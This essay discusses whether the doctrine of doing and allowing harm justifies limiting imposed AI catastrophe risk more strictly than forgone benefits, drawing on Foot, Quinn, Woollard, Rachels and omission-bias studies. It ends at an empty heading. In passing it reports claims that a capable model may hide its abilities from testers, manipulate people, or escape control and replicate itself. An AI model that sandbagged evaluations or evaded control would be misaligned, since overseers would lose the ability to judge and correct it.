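# Doing and allowing harm as a reason to limit imposed AI risk more strictly than forgone benefits

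## What the asymmetry claims and what it answers

In moral philosophy, the doctrine of doing and allowing is the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing equal harm to happen. In the debate over advanced AI, it supports a rule, here called the asymmetry, that a developer who exposes everyone to a new chance of catastrophe must meet a stricter standard than someone who leaves existing diseases and dangers unrelieved. The asymmetry bears on whether to halt AI, meaning to stop or delay the development of more capable systems, either voluntarily or by law.

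People who favour a halt cite the danger and how little anyone knows about its size. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, said that the field aims to build superintelligence (AI far smarter than all humans) and does not know how to do so safely. Estimates of the danger are personal judgements and vary widely. Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown.

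The disagreement does not reassure supporters of a halt. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, says that no reliable estimates exist for the risk of releasing new AI models, and that developers should have to show before release that the risk is small. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

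The reply is that a halt is dangerous too, and that nobody has measured that danger either. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, denies that there is any safe option. He writes that without superintelligence, disease, ageing and other causes will go on killing 170,000 people a day, and humanity will remain exposed to existential risk from other technologies, a risk he expects to grow. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will die before long without the operation. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, goes further, arguing that a pause would probably end the investment boom that drives AI progress, that superintelligence would then likely never be built, and that this would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Häggström, a critic of Bostrom, agrees in *Full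 speed ahead* that one should consider the pros and cons of any action.

Daily deaths can be counted, but estimates of how many superintelligence would prevent, how soon, and how likely it would be to avert a war or an engineered pandemic are guesses of the same quality as Irving's 50%. Halting AI therefore also carries an unquantified risk of catastrophe. If such a risk is reason enough to stop building AI, it also seems to be reason enough not to stop, in which case no choice satisfies the principle.

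Defenders of the asymmetry answer that the two risks differ morally even if they are equal in size. Suppose that building superintelligence brings a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that a halt leaves a 10% chance that all 8 billion die in a war or pandemic that superintelligence would have averted. Each course carries 800 million expected deaths, so the numbers alone give no reason to prefer either. The asymmetry favours a halt, because developers who built superintelligence would have caused the deaths, while people who halted would have failed to prevent deaths that came from elsewhere. This argument is unnecessary where building is plainly the worse bet, but it matters when the totals are close or favour building.

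### Terms

- Doing harm means being the agent whose conduct brings the harm about. Hosein, in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, gives the example of whacking someone's toe with a mallet.
- Allowing harm means failing to prevent a harm that one could have prevented and did not bring about. In Hosein's matching example, a heavy jar lands on the toe while a bystander who could have deflected it stands by.
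- An imposed risk is a chance of harm that one party's conduct creates for others. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.
- A background risk is a chance of harm that people already face, such as the chance of dying of heart disease.
- A forgone benefit is a good, including relief from background risk, that people miss because nobody builds AI or because it comes late. A patient who dies the year before an AI-designed cure would have arrived has missed one.
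- The expected outcome is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, then summed. Häggström works out that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, though he warns that such sums are on shaky ground when the probability is tiny and the stakes are vast.
- A tolerance criterion is a rule saying how much risk an activity may carry and still go ahead. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives one: developers should bring existential risk from AI down to a negligible level, for instance under 0.001% per century.

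Criteria for tolerable risk vary widely. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, sees no good enough reason to halt AI development if the chance of extinction is below 2%. His limit is two thousand times the one in the *Overview*, but the two aren't directly comparable because his covers AI development as a whole and the other is a rate per century. Häggström points out that if developers instead allowed a 2% risk for each new model, the probability that humanity is still alive after 35 releases would be 0.98 to the 35th power, or about 49%.

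A low limit does not have to depend on the asymmetry. The *Overview* argues for one on the grounds that extinction is permanent and global, which someone who cares only about expected outcomes can accept. The asymmetry adds a reason for a one-sided limit, which caps the harm developers may risk causing but not the harm that continues while they wait.

### Foot's rescue case

The modern debate goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. Her best-known argument for the doctrine, in *Killing and Letting Die*, compares two stories in which rescuers are driving a jeep to save five people from drowning in the tide. In the first, they hear of one more person, in danger from some other disaster, whom they could stop to save only by letting the five die. In the second, they can reach the five only by driving over a man trapped on the road, who is in no danger except from the jeep. In both stories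 one person dies if the rescuers go on and five die if they stop, but Foot thinks it clear that they may go on only in the first.

Hosein retells the second story as Driver, in which a man has fallen on the road and broken his leg. Hosein explains the verdict by arguing that the duty not to kill one person outweighs the duty to save five. The same verdict holds in a case from Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, where a mountain rescue worker is taking two badly injured men to hospital. The worker may leave a third man in the path of a rolling boulder if stopping would mean the two die, but may not push the boulder at him to clear the road.

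Foot explains the difference by asking who started the "fatal sequence", her term for a chain of events that ends in a death. Rescuers who pass by allow a sequence to continue, while those who drive over the man start one. On her view, this distinction matters even when nobody intends the death, so a manufacturer may not knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while making a substance that would save many. The asymmetry is appealing because an AI developer who puts people at risk while pursuing cures for disease resembles that manufacturer. But in Foot's stories the death is certain and the man on the road gains nothing from the rescue, whereas AI development imposes a risk of death on people who may also benefit from it.

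Allowing harm can still be wrong. Foot holds that people often have strict duties to prevent harm, and Hosein defends only the claim that duties not to harm weigh more than duties to aid. The doctrine also does not imply that every wrongful killing is worse than every wrongful failure to save. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports the philosopher Warren Quinn's comparison with privacy. The right against police entry gives way more easily, because the police can enter a home without permission on grounds that would never excuse an ordinary citizen. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by anybody else. Quinn thought, similarly, that doing harm needs a much stronger justification than allowing it, but that an agent who lacks any justification may be equally to blame in either case. The asymmetry is likewise a claim about what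 it takes to justify a risk, and a death from a rogue AI is no worse for the person who dies than a death from cancer.

### Distinctions to keep separate

The distinction between doing and allowing harm is different from the distinction between intending and foreseeing it. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, recalls merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous. They did not want anyone to die and could have said that the deaths were no part of their plan, but they still killed their customers. Someone can also intend a death but only allow it, as when he lets a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune. Saying that a developer would be doing harm therefore does not imply that the developer wants it.

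The distinction between action and inaction is closer to the one between doing and allowing harm, but the two don't always match. Most doing involves acting and most allowing involves staying still, but Foot notes that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a donor lets a starving child die through an action, telephoning her attorney to cancel a payment. Philosophers still argue over such cases. Quinn defined doing harm by whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm is an action, and Woollard objects that he never explained what makes something an action.

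Halting AI development would take a great deal of activity, including laws, inspections and perhaps orders to shut down computing facilities. If doing harm were simply a matter of acting, this might seem to put regulators on the same footing as developers. Hosein resists that inference in the case of criminal justice. A government has to spend money on courts and monitors both to prevent wrongful convictions and to prevent crime, but it does harm to an innocent person when it imprisons her and does not do harm to a householder when it fails to stop a burglary. This leaves open whether a ban harms anyone in some way other than by involving activity.

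The distinction between doing and allowing harm is also separate from the distinction between certain and merely probable harm, though people confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poisoner who adds small quantities of poison to her victim's meals, with a 20% chance that it will not kill him. If he dies, she has killed him, even though his death was not certain. If only one person can water a plant and she doesn't, its death is certain, but she has still only allowed it to die. So the developers' part in an AI catastrophe does not count as allowing just because the catastrophe is uncertain, and a halt does not count as killing just because thousands will almost certainly die of disease tomorrow.

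However, probability may matter morally in its own right, and the classic cases are little help with it. Foot notes that a man in the path of a runaway tram might survive by finding a foothold at the side of the tunnel, but she sets this uncertainty aside to test a different principle. We need a further argument to extend a rule against running someone over to cover a small chance of doing so.

### What a halt may forgo

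A halt may deprive people of relief from harms they already face, or of improvements to lives that are going well. Bostrom hopes superintelligence will bring both. He imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that a patient has lost to Alzheimer's disease, and he expects new levels of flourishing. His model treats longer life and better life separately, with one pair of figures for the annual risk of death before and after superintelligence and another for quality of life.

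Among forgone benefits, the doctrine of doing and allowing applies directly only to those that would have relieved a harm. Leaving a curable disease uncured allows harm, which under the doctrine is less serious than doing equal harm. Missing out on an improvement to an already good life is not a harm in the ordinary sense. The *Overview* mentions enthusiasts for rapid development who suggest that humanity loses access to another galaxy with each year of delay. Anyone who considers that loss less serious than an imposed risk of death needs a separate premise, that harms count for more than benefits of the same size. One can accept this premise without accepting the doctrine, and vice versa.

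Ageing is hard to classify as either a harm or the lack of an improvement. Bostrom lists it with disease among the things that kill people every day, but much of what he hopes to gain by defeating it is centuries of life that no human has ever had. The doctrine covers nearly all of what delay would lose if losing those centuries is a harm, but far less if they are an improvement.

### Three positions

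There are three positions on how much weight the asymmetry deserves. The strict position is that no amount of forgone benefit can justify imposing more than a negligible risk of catastrophe on other people. The outcome-based position is that only the expected outcome matters, so a death counts the same whether someone caused it or failed to prevent it. The middle position, a form of threshold deontology, is that imposing harm is worse than allowing it, but a large enough good can still justify imposing it.

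## The case for treating imposed risk more strictly

People who hold the strict position think there are things nobody may do to a person without her agreement, however much good would come of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights, the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 work began the modern revival of this view. Nozick called rights "side constraints", meaning that they limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, rather than being goals themselves. On this view, it is wrong to violate one person's right even to prevent several violations elsewhere. A developer who accepted this view could not defend a dangerous system by predicting that it would stop wars and so prevent more killings than it might cause.

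Critics see this as squeamishness. Woollard sets out their challenge in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*. If someone suffers serious harm and you could have acted so that they didn't, how can it matter whether you did the harm or merely allowed it? She finds the challenge compelling, and she doesn't think it can be answered by comparing cases of doing harm with similar cases of allowing it. People react differently to different pairs of cases (in James Rachels's bathtub cases, drowning a child seems no worse than watching him drown), and even a strong reaction shows only that people treat the distinction as important. A defender has to connect the distinction with something more basic. Quinn and Woollard connect it with a person's authority over her own body, while Samuel Scheffler connects it with what it takes to hold anyone responsible.

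### Quinn on authority over one's body

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends the doctrine by way of rights. A negative right is a right against interference, such as the right not to be run over. A positive right is a right to goods or help, such as the right to be pulled out of the water. Foot had already argued that negative rights are the stronger, so that the greater good may excuse a refusal to help where it would not excuse an attack. Woollard agrees with Foot about the rights, but objects that this claim needs defending as much as the doctrine does. Quinn tries to defend it by ruling out the alternatives:

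1. Positive rights cannot be the stronger. If they were, we ought to kill two people whenever that would save one. But the two would then be in danger of death and would have positive rights to rescue, which together outweigh the right of the one. Anyone who followed this ranking would have to kill them and save them.
2. Suppose instead that the two sorts of right are equally strong. Then only the totals matter. Rescuers may crush the man trapped on the road whenever other people stand to gain more than he stands to lose.
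3. In that case the man has no real say. If he would lose more than the others would gain, the balance of costs already explains why the rescuers must stop, and his refusal adds nothing to it. If they would gain more, his refusal counts for nothing.
4. A body belongs to someone only if his say over what happens to it can override the greater needs of others. So if the man's body is his own, negative rights must be the stronger.

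Quinn writes that without such rights, a person's body would seem to "belong to the human community", which could use it in whatever way served the community best. In a later passage he calls this a grave indignity, because a person is made up of his body and mind and has ends of his own. He does not argue that people live longer or better where everyone respects these rights, so statistics showing that a policy of minimising deaths saves more lives would not refute him.

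Quinn defends a person's right to decide what happens to his body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the ban on harming him has to lapse when he wants the harm, since otherwise it would bind him like everyone else and he would have no special say over his body.

If superintelligence would save more lives than it put at risk, someone who cares only about expected outcomes would conclude that it should be built. Quinn would also ask who may decide to risk these particular lives. On his view, a developer who answers by citing the net number of lives saved is treating other people's bodies as a common resource.

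### Howard-Snyder's complaint and Woollard's repair

The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder replied that Quinn had not shown why negative rights deserve the protection. We could instead divide rights into those of children and those of adults, or into rights over the upper and lower halves of the body, and let one set override the other whenever they conflict. These schemes would be arbitrary, but she sees no better rationale for Quinn's. Her objection matters for AI because the people who would lose by a delay have bodies too. If a strong right to rescue would do as much to make a person's life her own, a cancer patient could object to the delay as forcefully as anyone else can object to the risk.

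Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to fill the gap by working out what doing harm and belonging are and showing that they fit together. Her main cases resemble the mountain rescue, except that the driver, Bob, is trying to save himself. A snake has bitten him, and he will die unless he gets to hospital. Most people think he may drive on instead of parking his car in the path of a boulder that is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. But they think he may not push the boulder onto Victor to clear the road.

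Woollard starts from Foot's idea of the sequence of events leading to a death. Some facts are part of the sequence and others are only background. When a boulder crushes Victor, its rolling downhill is part of the sequence, while the absence of a wall that would have stopped it is background. On her account, an agent does harm if some fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence, and allows harm if all the relevant facts about his behaviour are background. Facts about what is the case normally count as part of a sequence, but facts about what is not the case, such as the absence of a barrier, normally don't.

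There is an important exception. Suppose a parked car already stands between Victor and the boulder, and Bob drives it away. If the car is Bob's, he has only withdrawn his own help, so he allows Victor to die. If the car is Victor's, Bob has taken away protection Victor had provided for himself, so he does harm, as he would by removing someone's parachute before a jump. Whether an agent does harm therefore depends in part on what belongs to whom.

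Woollard then describes two ways of intruding on what belongs to someone else. A driver who hits a pedestrian intrudes on the pedestrian's body. Woollard calls this causal imposition. A rule that required the driver to swerve into a tree to save a pedestrian from some other danger would treat the driver's body and car as available for the pedestrian's use. Woollard calls this normative imposition. A person needs protection from both for anything to belong to her. Woollard borrows from A. M. Honoré's account of legal ownership, in which an owner has the right to exclusive control of a thing and the right to use it. She lacks exclusive control if other people may alter or destroy the thing whenever they need to, and she lacks the right to use it if she must hand it over whenever that would make the world better.

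Neither right obliges other people to keep her belongings in good condition. Nobody infringes a woman's authority over her body when a sudden storm soaks her, even if a man beside her has a spare umbrella. Woollard can therefore explain to Howard-Snyder what is special about negative rights. A right that covered only the upper half of the body would leave strangers free to do as they liked with the lower half. A constraint against doing harm prohibits other people from interfering with what is hers to control, and a permission to allow harm means she doesn't have to use it to meet their needs.

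An opponent can still reject the starting point. Woollard considers someone who says that our relation to our bodies is like belonging but neutral between doing and allowing. She replies that we need both protections to recognise properly how we are related to our bodies. This will persuade people who already think of their bodies as theirs in her sense, which is probably most people. It has less force against a utilitarian who accepts that no one's needs give them a privileged claim on anything, even their own kidneys.

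A patient with a fatal disease that superintelligence might cure is in a position like Bob's. If Woollard is right, the patient isn't permitted to save himself by imposing a lethal danger on other people, and neither are developers acting on his behalf. Her defence of allowing harm protects people from having to give up their own bodies and resources. It therefore covers a researcher who declines to work on AI, but it doesn't obviously cover a government that stops willing researchers.

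### Scheffler on responsibility

Scheffler (2004) defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm without saying exactly where it lies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, someone who holds herself to a moral requirement sees herself as having reasons to act in one way rather than another, and sees it as her job to regulate her conduct by those reasons. Regulating her conduct is something she does, not something she lets happen. So anyone who takes moral requirements seriously already accepts a special responsibility for what she does.

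Scheffler then argues that the requirements themselves must reflect this. If morality required only that people make the best use of their causal opportunities, an engineer deciding whether to release an AI system would regard her own choice as just another means to the best result. But people who hold each other responsible think that those who fall short deserve blame, and whether someone deserves blame doesn't depend on whether blaming her would do any good. He concludes that a purely instrumental view of agency is unstable when combined with the practice of holding people responsible.

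The second step is weaker. A defender of the outcome-based position could agree that blame has to be deserved, but argue that people deserve it for failing to bring about the best outcome they could, whether by acting or by standing by. We blame people who watch a child drown, for example. If Scheffler's argument works, it explains why developers must answer for a catastrophe they cause but not, in the same way, for every illness they might have cured, though it doesn't establish how much risk they may take.

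### New threats and redirected threats

Even people who accept the doctrine usually think it is sometimes permissible to kill one person to save five. Foot compared two cases. In one, a judge can prevent a riot that would kill five people only by framing and executing an innocent man. In the other, the driver of a runaway trolley can avoid running over five people only by steering it toward one. She thought the driver may steer toward the one person, but the judge may not execute the innocent man. The doctrine seemed to explain both verdicts, because the judge must choose between killing one person and letting five die, while the driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers.

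In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. If the bystander leaves the switch alone, he has killed nobody, so like the judge, he must choose between killing one and letting five die. Yet it seems that he may turn the trolley. Most people also think that he may not push a man in front of it to save the five. Shaver's *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (2011) defines the trolley problem as the problem of justifying both judgments together.

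The usual explanation for why the bystander may divert the trolley is that he doesn't add to the dangers in the world. The trolley will kill someone whatever he does, and he only makes it kill fewer people. He does harm the man on the side track, who was safe until then. But the manufacturer in Foot's example, who makes a life-saving substance in a way that releases deadly fumes, deals with one danger by creating another. The first danger could not have been redirected at the person who breathes the fumes. Philosophers still dispute why this should make so large a difference.

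Derek Parfit used the bystander to attack the doctrine. He argued that if the bystander may turn the trolley, the fact that a threat is heading towards one group rather than another gives no reason to leave it on its course. Frances Kamm replied with a case in which each track has five people on it. The bystander can do nothing and let five die, or turn the trolley and kill five. If doing harm were no harder to justify than allowing it, he should be indifferent, but Kamm thinks it clear that he must not touch the switch. So when he may turn the trolley onto one person to save five, the objection to killing still applies, but saving the extra lives is enough to overcome it.

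In the earlier choice between building superintelligence and halting, each option carries 800 million expected deaths, so the choice has the same structure as Kamm's case. If Kamm is right about the trolley, a tie counts against the option that requires killing. The parallel is imperfect because Kamm's ten potential victims form two separate groups, whereas the same 8 billion people face both dangers in the AI case.

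Thomson later decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley. In 2008 she gave him a third option, sending the trolley down a track where it would kill him. Few people would choose that, and she argued that someone unwilling to make this sacrifice himself may not impose it on a stranger, just as he may not steal a wallet to give the money to charity. She thought turning the trolley was wrong even when the bystander cannot sacrifice himself. On this view there is no trolley problem to solve, since he may neither turn the trolley nor push the man.

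Other philosophers were not convinced by Thomson's later view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, FitzPatrick replied that stealing is wrong except in exceptional cases, and that a runaway trolley is such a case. He argued that morality cannot demand that people give up their lives, but that the reasons for reducing the number of deaths are still compelling when people are unwilling to sacrifice themselves. Graham, in *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, also considers her view mistaken, though illuminating.

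AI developers would die along with everyone else in a catastrophe, so Thomson could not accuse them of sparing themselves. But sharing a risk does not entitle them to impose it on others, just as a donor who gives away all his own money has no right to give away his neighbour's. If Thomson was right in 2008, developers cannot defend themselves by saying that they are only redirecting a threat. That defence works if her critics are right, provided that developers are in fact redirecting a threat.

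### Whether building AI creates a new threat

Building superintelligence to cure diseases looks more like Foot's manufacturer than like the bystander. The bystander steers an existing threat towards fewer people, whereas a rogue AI would be a new danger, and cancer would still go on killing until someone found a cure. Foot counted both starting a fatal sequence and keeping one going when it would otherwise have stopped as doing harm. She counted removing an obstacle to one as allowing harm. By her test, a company whose system escapes control and kills people has started a fatal sequence, while a company that never builds the system has failed to stop the ones already under way.

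This comparison assumes that the developers remain responsible for what their system does. Woollard sets aside harms that occur wholly through another person's independent will, and someone might claim that a sufficiently autonomous AI has such a will. But a company that used this defence would be admitting that it had released something it could not control.

A single company in a race can more plausibly be compared to the bystander. If its rivals are about to build a dangerous AI anyway, a threat is already on its way, and a more careful company might reduce the number of deaths by building the AI first. Häggström lists two such beliefs among the leading companies' likely motives: that someone else will build superintelligence if they don't, and that it is important for humanity that they in particular build it first. He replies that explaining someone's behaviour does not excuse it.

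The history he recounts also weakens the trolley comparison, because the threat did not exist until the industry began to build it. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and then xAI grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Each new company could say it was steering an existing threat in a safer direction, but each also added a competitor to the race.

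### The taxi driver and Russian roulette

Häggström published his paper in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5. He compares the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, with the taxi driver at the opening bridge, whose proposal any sane passenger would refuse. He sees three differences between the cases and thinks each gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. First, the passengers can calculate their risk, but nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from a new AI model. Second, about 8 billion lives are at stake instead of four, although GPT-5 might also do much more good than saving five minutes. Third, the driver asks his passengers for permission, while Altman has asked almost nobody.

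The computer scientist Stuart Russell has more bluntly compared AI companies to people playing Russian roulette with all of humanity. In 2023, according to Häggström, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25%. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers carries a risk within that range, about 17%. Like the poisoner whose doses might have failed, a gunman who fires such a revolver at a stranger has killed her if the chamber is loaded, even though she was likely to survive.

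Both comparisons are easy to accept because they leave out almost everything that makes AI a hard case. The driver saves only five minutes and the roulette victim gains nothing, so someone who cares only about expected outcomes would also condemn the driver and the gunman. To see what the doctrine adds, we have to give the driver a good reason to jump. Suppose he has three passengers and is carrying blood for a hospital patient, whose chance of dying rises by five percentage points if it arrives five minutes late. Jumping still carries a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, so the expected deaths are 0.04 if he jumps and 0.05 if he waits. On the outcome-based position, he should jump. On the strict position, he still may not jump unless his passengers agree, because he would be creating a danger to them in order to reduce one he did not create. This verdict assumes that a right not to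 be killed includes some right against a 1% chance of being killed, which needs a separate argument.

Häggström never mentions the doctrine of doing and allowing, and most of his case doesn't depend on it. A supporter of the outcome-based position could share his worries about unknown probabilities and enormous stakes. Only his complaint about permission comes close to Quinn's idea that a person has a say over her own life that cannot be overridden just because the benefits outweigh the harms overall. He still concludes that it is "morally impermissible" to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone.

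He also judges people by what they knew when they acted. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work highly desirable. The test went ahead without igniting the atmosphere. Häggström thinks this does not vindicate the people in charge, because they did not know that the atmosphere couldn't ignite. He sees a similarity in the GPT-4 technical report, where OpenAI wrote that the model was probably not yet capable of replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and that more research was needed. OpenAI released GPT-4 anyway, as it later did GPT-5. The world survived both, but that does not show that OpenAI was entitled to take the risk, just as a safe landing would not show that the taxi driver was entitled to jump the canal.

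Häggström doubts that developers' current tests can provide the proof of safety he demands. Testers cannot try every situation a model will encounter in use, and a capable model may hide its abilities from them. Testing a model also requires running it, which may itself be dangerous if the model is good at manipulating people. If he is right, demanding proof of safety amounts, for now, to demanding a halt.

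### How much the argument establishes

Häggström would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a one in 10³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, and he accepts that some level of risk from AI must be tolerable. He declines to specify that level or how large a benefit would make a given risk worth taking, but he says the tolerable level is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

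The philosophers' arguments also don't establish how much more weight doing harm should get than allowing it. Quinn holds that a person's say over her body must be able to override the greater needs of others, but those needs could be greater by one life or by a million. In Kamm's case with five people on each track, causing a death counts for more than allowing one, but the verdict would be the same whether it counted for slightly more or a thousand times more.

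Woollard thinks protection must have some force even in emergencies but need not be absolute. Her car would still be hers, she thinks, if she had to use it to take a heart attack victim to hospital. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, who also grounds rights in the status of persons, allows that some evils are great enough to justify murdering an innocent person to prevent them. So defenders of the doctrine can reasonably demand a stronger justification from a developer than from someone who leaves a disease uncured, and can reject benefits that only slightly outweigh the harms. But they cannot derive a limit of 0.001% or 2% from the doctrine, and they need a further argument to show that no benefit would ever be large enough.

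## The case for comparing expected outcomes on both sides

On the outcome-based view, a developer and a supporter of a halt should both estimate how many people each choice would kill, save or benefit. In the earlier example, where both choices carry 800 million expected deaths, one fewer expected death from building would be enough to favor building. Defenders of this view have to argue that the distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't matter in itself, and explain why so many people feel that it does.

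### Rachels on killing and letting die

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) criticized the American Medical Association's policy at the time, which allowed doctors to stop extraordinary treatment of a dying patient but condemned mercy killing. He thought the policy was cruel in practice, because a patient with incurable throat cancer and untreatable pain may suffer longer if the doctor withdraws treatment than if the doctor gives a lethal injection. He also thought it made life and death depend on irrelevant facts. Some babies with Down's syndrome are born with a blocked intestine, and parents and doctors sometimes decided against the operation to clear it and let the baby die, while babies with Down's syndrome and a healthy intestine lived. Rachels argued that if the syndrome was the real reason for letting a baby die, the state of the baby's intestine should not have determined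 whether it lived.

Rachels traced the policy to the belief that killing is in itself worse than letting die, and devised two cases to test it. Smith will inherit a large sum if his six-year-old cousin dies. He goes into the bathroom while the boy is in the bath, drowns him and makes the death look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he comes in the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the boy's head back under, but he doesn't need to, and he watches him drown. Rachels thinks Jones behaved no better than Smith. If letting die were less bad in itself than killing, Jones could plead that he only stood there, and Rachels calls that plea "a grotesque perversion of moral reasoning".

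Since one man kills, the other lets die, and everything else is the same, Rachels concludes that the "bare difference" between killing and letting die has no moral importance. He thinks people believe otherwise because most killings they read about are murders, while most people they hear of letting someone die are doctors acting out of kindness, so they attribute to killing itself a moral difference that comes from the motives. If he is right, a government that halted AI could not excuse the resulting deaths from disease by saying that it had only let them happen.

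Quinn replied that Rachels had tested the wrong thing, because the doctrine is about justification, not blame. Smith and Jones both act out of greed, so they may be equally wicked. To find a difference, we have to give them a good reason for what they do. Suppose Smith can save five other children only by drowning his cousin, while Jones can save the five only by leaving his cousin in the water. Most people would let Jones go to the five but would not let Smith drown the boy.

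The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected to drawing a general conclusion from one pair of cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Rachels assumes that a factor which matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. That would follow if each factor added or subtracted a fixed amount of wrongness, but moral factors might combine differently, such as by multiplying. Doubling changes ten but not zero, and in the same way the difference between killing and letting die could matter a great deal in one setting and not at all in another. Kagan also pointed out that the same method can be used to prove the opposite. If the killing seemed far worse in another equally well-matched pair, Rachels's reasoning would imply that killing is worse in general. Even so, Kagan was not defending the doctrine, and he later argued that nobody could draw the distinction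 in a way that both fitted ordinary judgments and mattered morally.

Kamm doubts that people really see Smith and Jones as equals. Suppose somebody could bring the boy back to life, but only by killing one man. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Scott Hill objects that the two cases don't match, because Smith never had the option of merely letting the boy die. He imagines a third man who finds the boy already drowning and kills him anyway, and judges this man worse than either of the others.

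These replies show that Rachels hasn't proved the distinction never matters, but they don't show that it does matter, and Quinn's reply leaves much of Rachels's argument intact. A government that halted AI for a bad reason, such as protecting a favoured industry from competition, could be as much to blame for the deaths that followed as a reckless developer would be for a catastrophe.

### Experiments on omission bias

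If the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no moral weight, there should be some other explanation of why people care about it. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, think that people apply a good rule of thumb too broadly. Someone who fails to prevent harm often didn't know about it, while someone who acts to cause harm usually did know and made some effort to cause it. It makes sense to judge the second person more harshly, but people still do so when the knowledge and intention are the same, which the paper calls omission bias. Spranca, Minsk and Baron add that this mistake is convenient, because people who hold themselves responsible only for the harm they cause don't have to worry about those they could have helped.

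In their first experiment, 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania read about John, a club tennis player due to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, to which Lendl is allergic. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it himself and John says nothing. Either way, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins. The students rated John's immorality on a scale from 0 to −100 and gave their reasons. They saw the endings side by side so that they would notice that John's intention was the same. Across the experiments, participants often rated harmful omissions as less immoral than equally harmful actions. Those who did so also tended to think that omissions do not cause outcomes.

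Judging John more leniently for keeping quiet harms nobody, but the same habit can lead to deaths. *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990) describes another question from this research, about a disease that kills 20% of patients and a treatment that cures it but kills 15%. In 13% of cases, people chose no treatment and said they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths. When the researchers swapped the two figures, so that the treatment was more dangerous than the disease, people chose it only 2% of the time. The reluctance was just as strong among people who imagined being the patient as among those who imagined being a doctor or a public-health official. A patient who accepts a risky treatment wrongs nobody else, so at least some of the reluctance to act must have a source other than the doctrine of doing and allowing.

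Ritov and Baron then ran an experiment with 53 students. They described a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it completely but kills some children through side effects. The students had to name the highest death rate from side effects at which the government should make the vaccine compulsory. Someone who only counted deaths would answer 9 in 10,000, because the vaccine would still save one child in every 10,000. Only 9% of the students gave an answer that high. Another 57% named a figure between 1 and 8, and 23% would not accept any deaths from the vaccine.

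The researchers also asked the students to suppose that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. The number of lives saved at each level of risk was the same as before, but the share of students who accepted the maximum risk rose from 9% to 47%. Most of the students, then, objected much more to killing a child who would otherwise have lived than to simply acting, or letting the government act. Foot had the same objection in the case of the man trapped on the road.

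Ritov and Baron consider this a mistake, and their argument does not depend on psychology. Suppose you must either kill five people or let ten die, with the victims drawn at random from the same population either way. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would prefer you to kill five. If you refuse, you go against the wishes of everyone you might have harmed. You may feel less regret, but Ritov and Baron think it selfish to protect your own feelings by letting more people die. This is the best argument for the outcome-based position on AI, where the same 8 billion people face the dangers of both building superintelligence and doing without it. The argument assumes that people care only about whether they die, not about who exposes them to the risk.

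Later researchers have disagreed about how strong the bias is. A 2022 meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman found a moderate effect overall, larger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions. If that is right, the effect is weaker for decisions, the kind of judgment that Quinn's version of the doctrine is about. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that the vaccination studies had neither established a general reluctance to vaccinate nor shown that such a reluctance would be a bias. The experiment with the 53 students has a clear weakness of this kind, because the programme it described was compulsory and some students objected to the compulsion, which a person can do without confusing acts and omissions. Ritov and Baron also mention earlier research in which people leaned towards action when the decision maker was in a position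 of responsibility, which might apply to a government deciding about AI.

### What the experiments can settle

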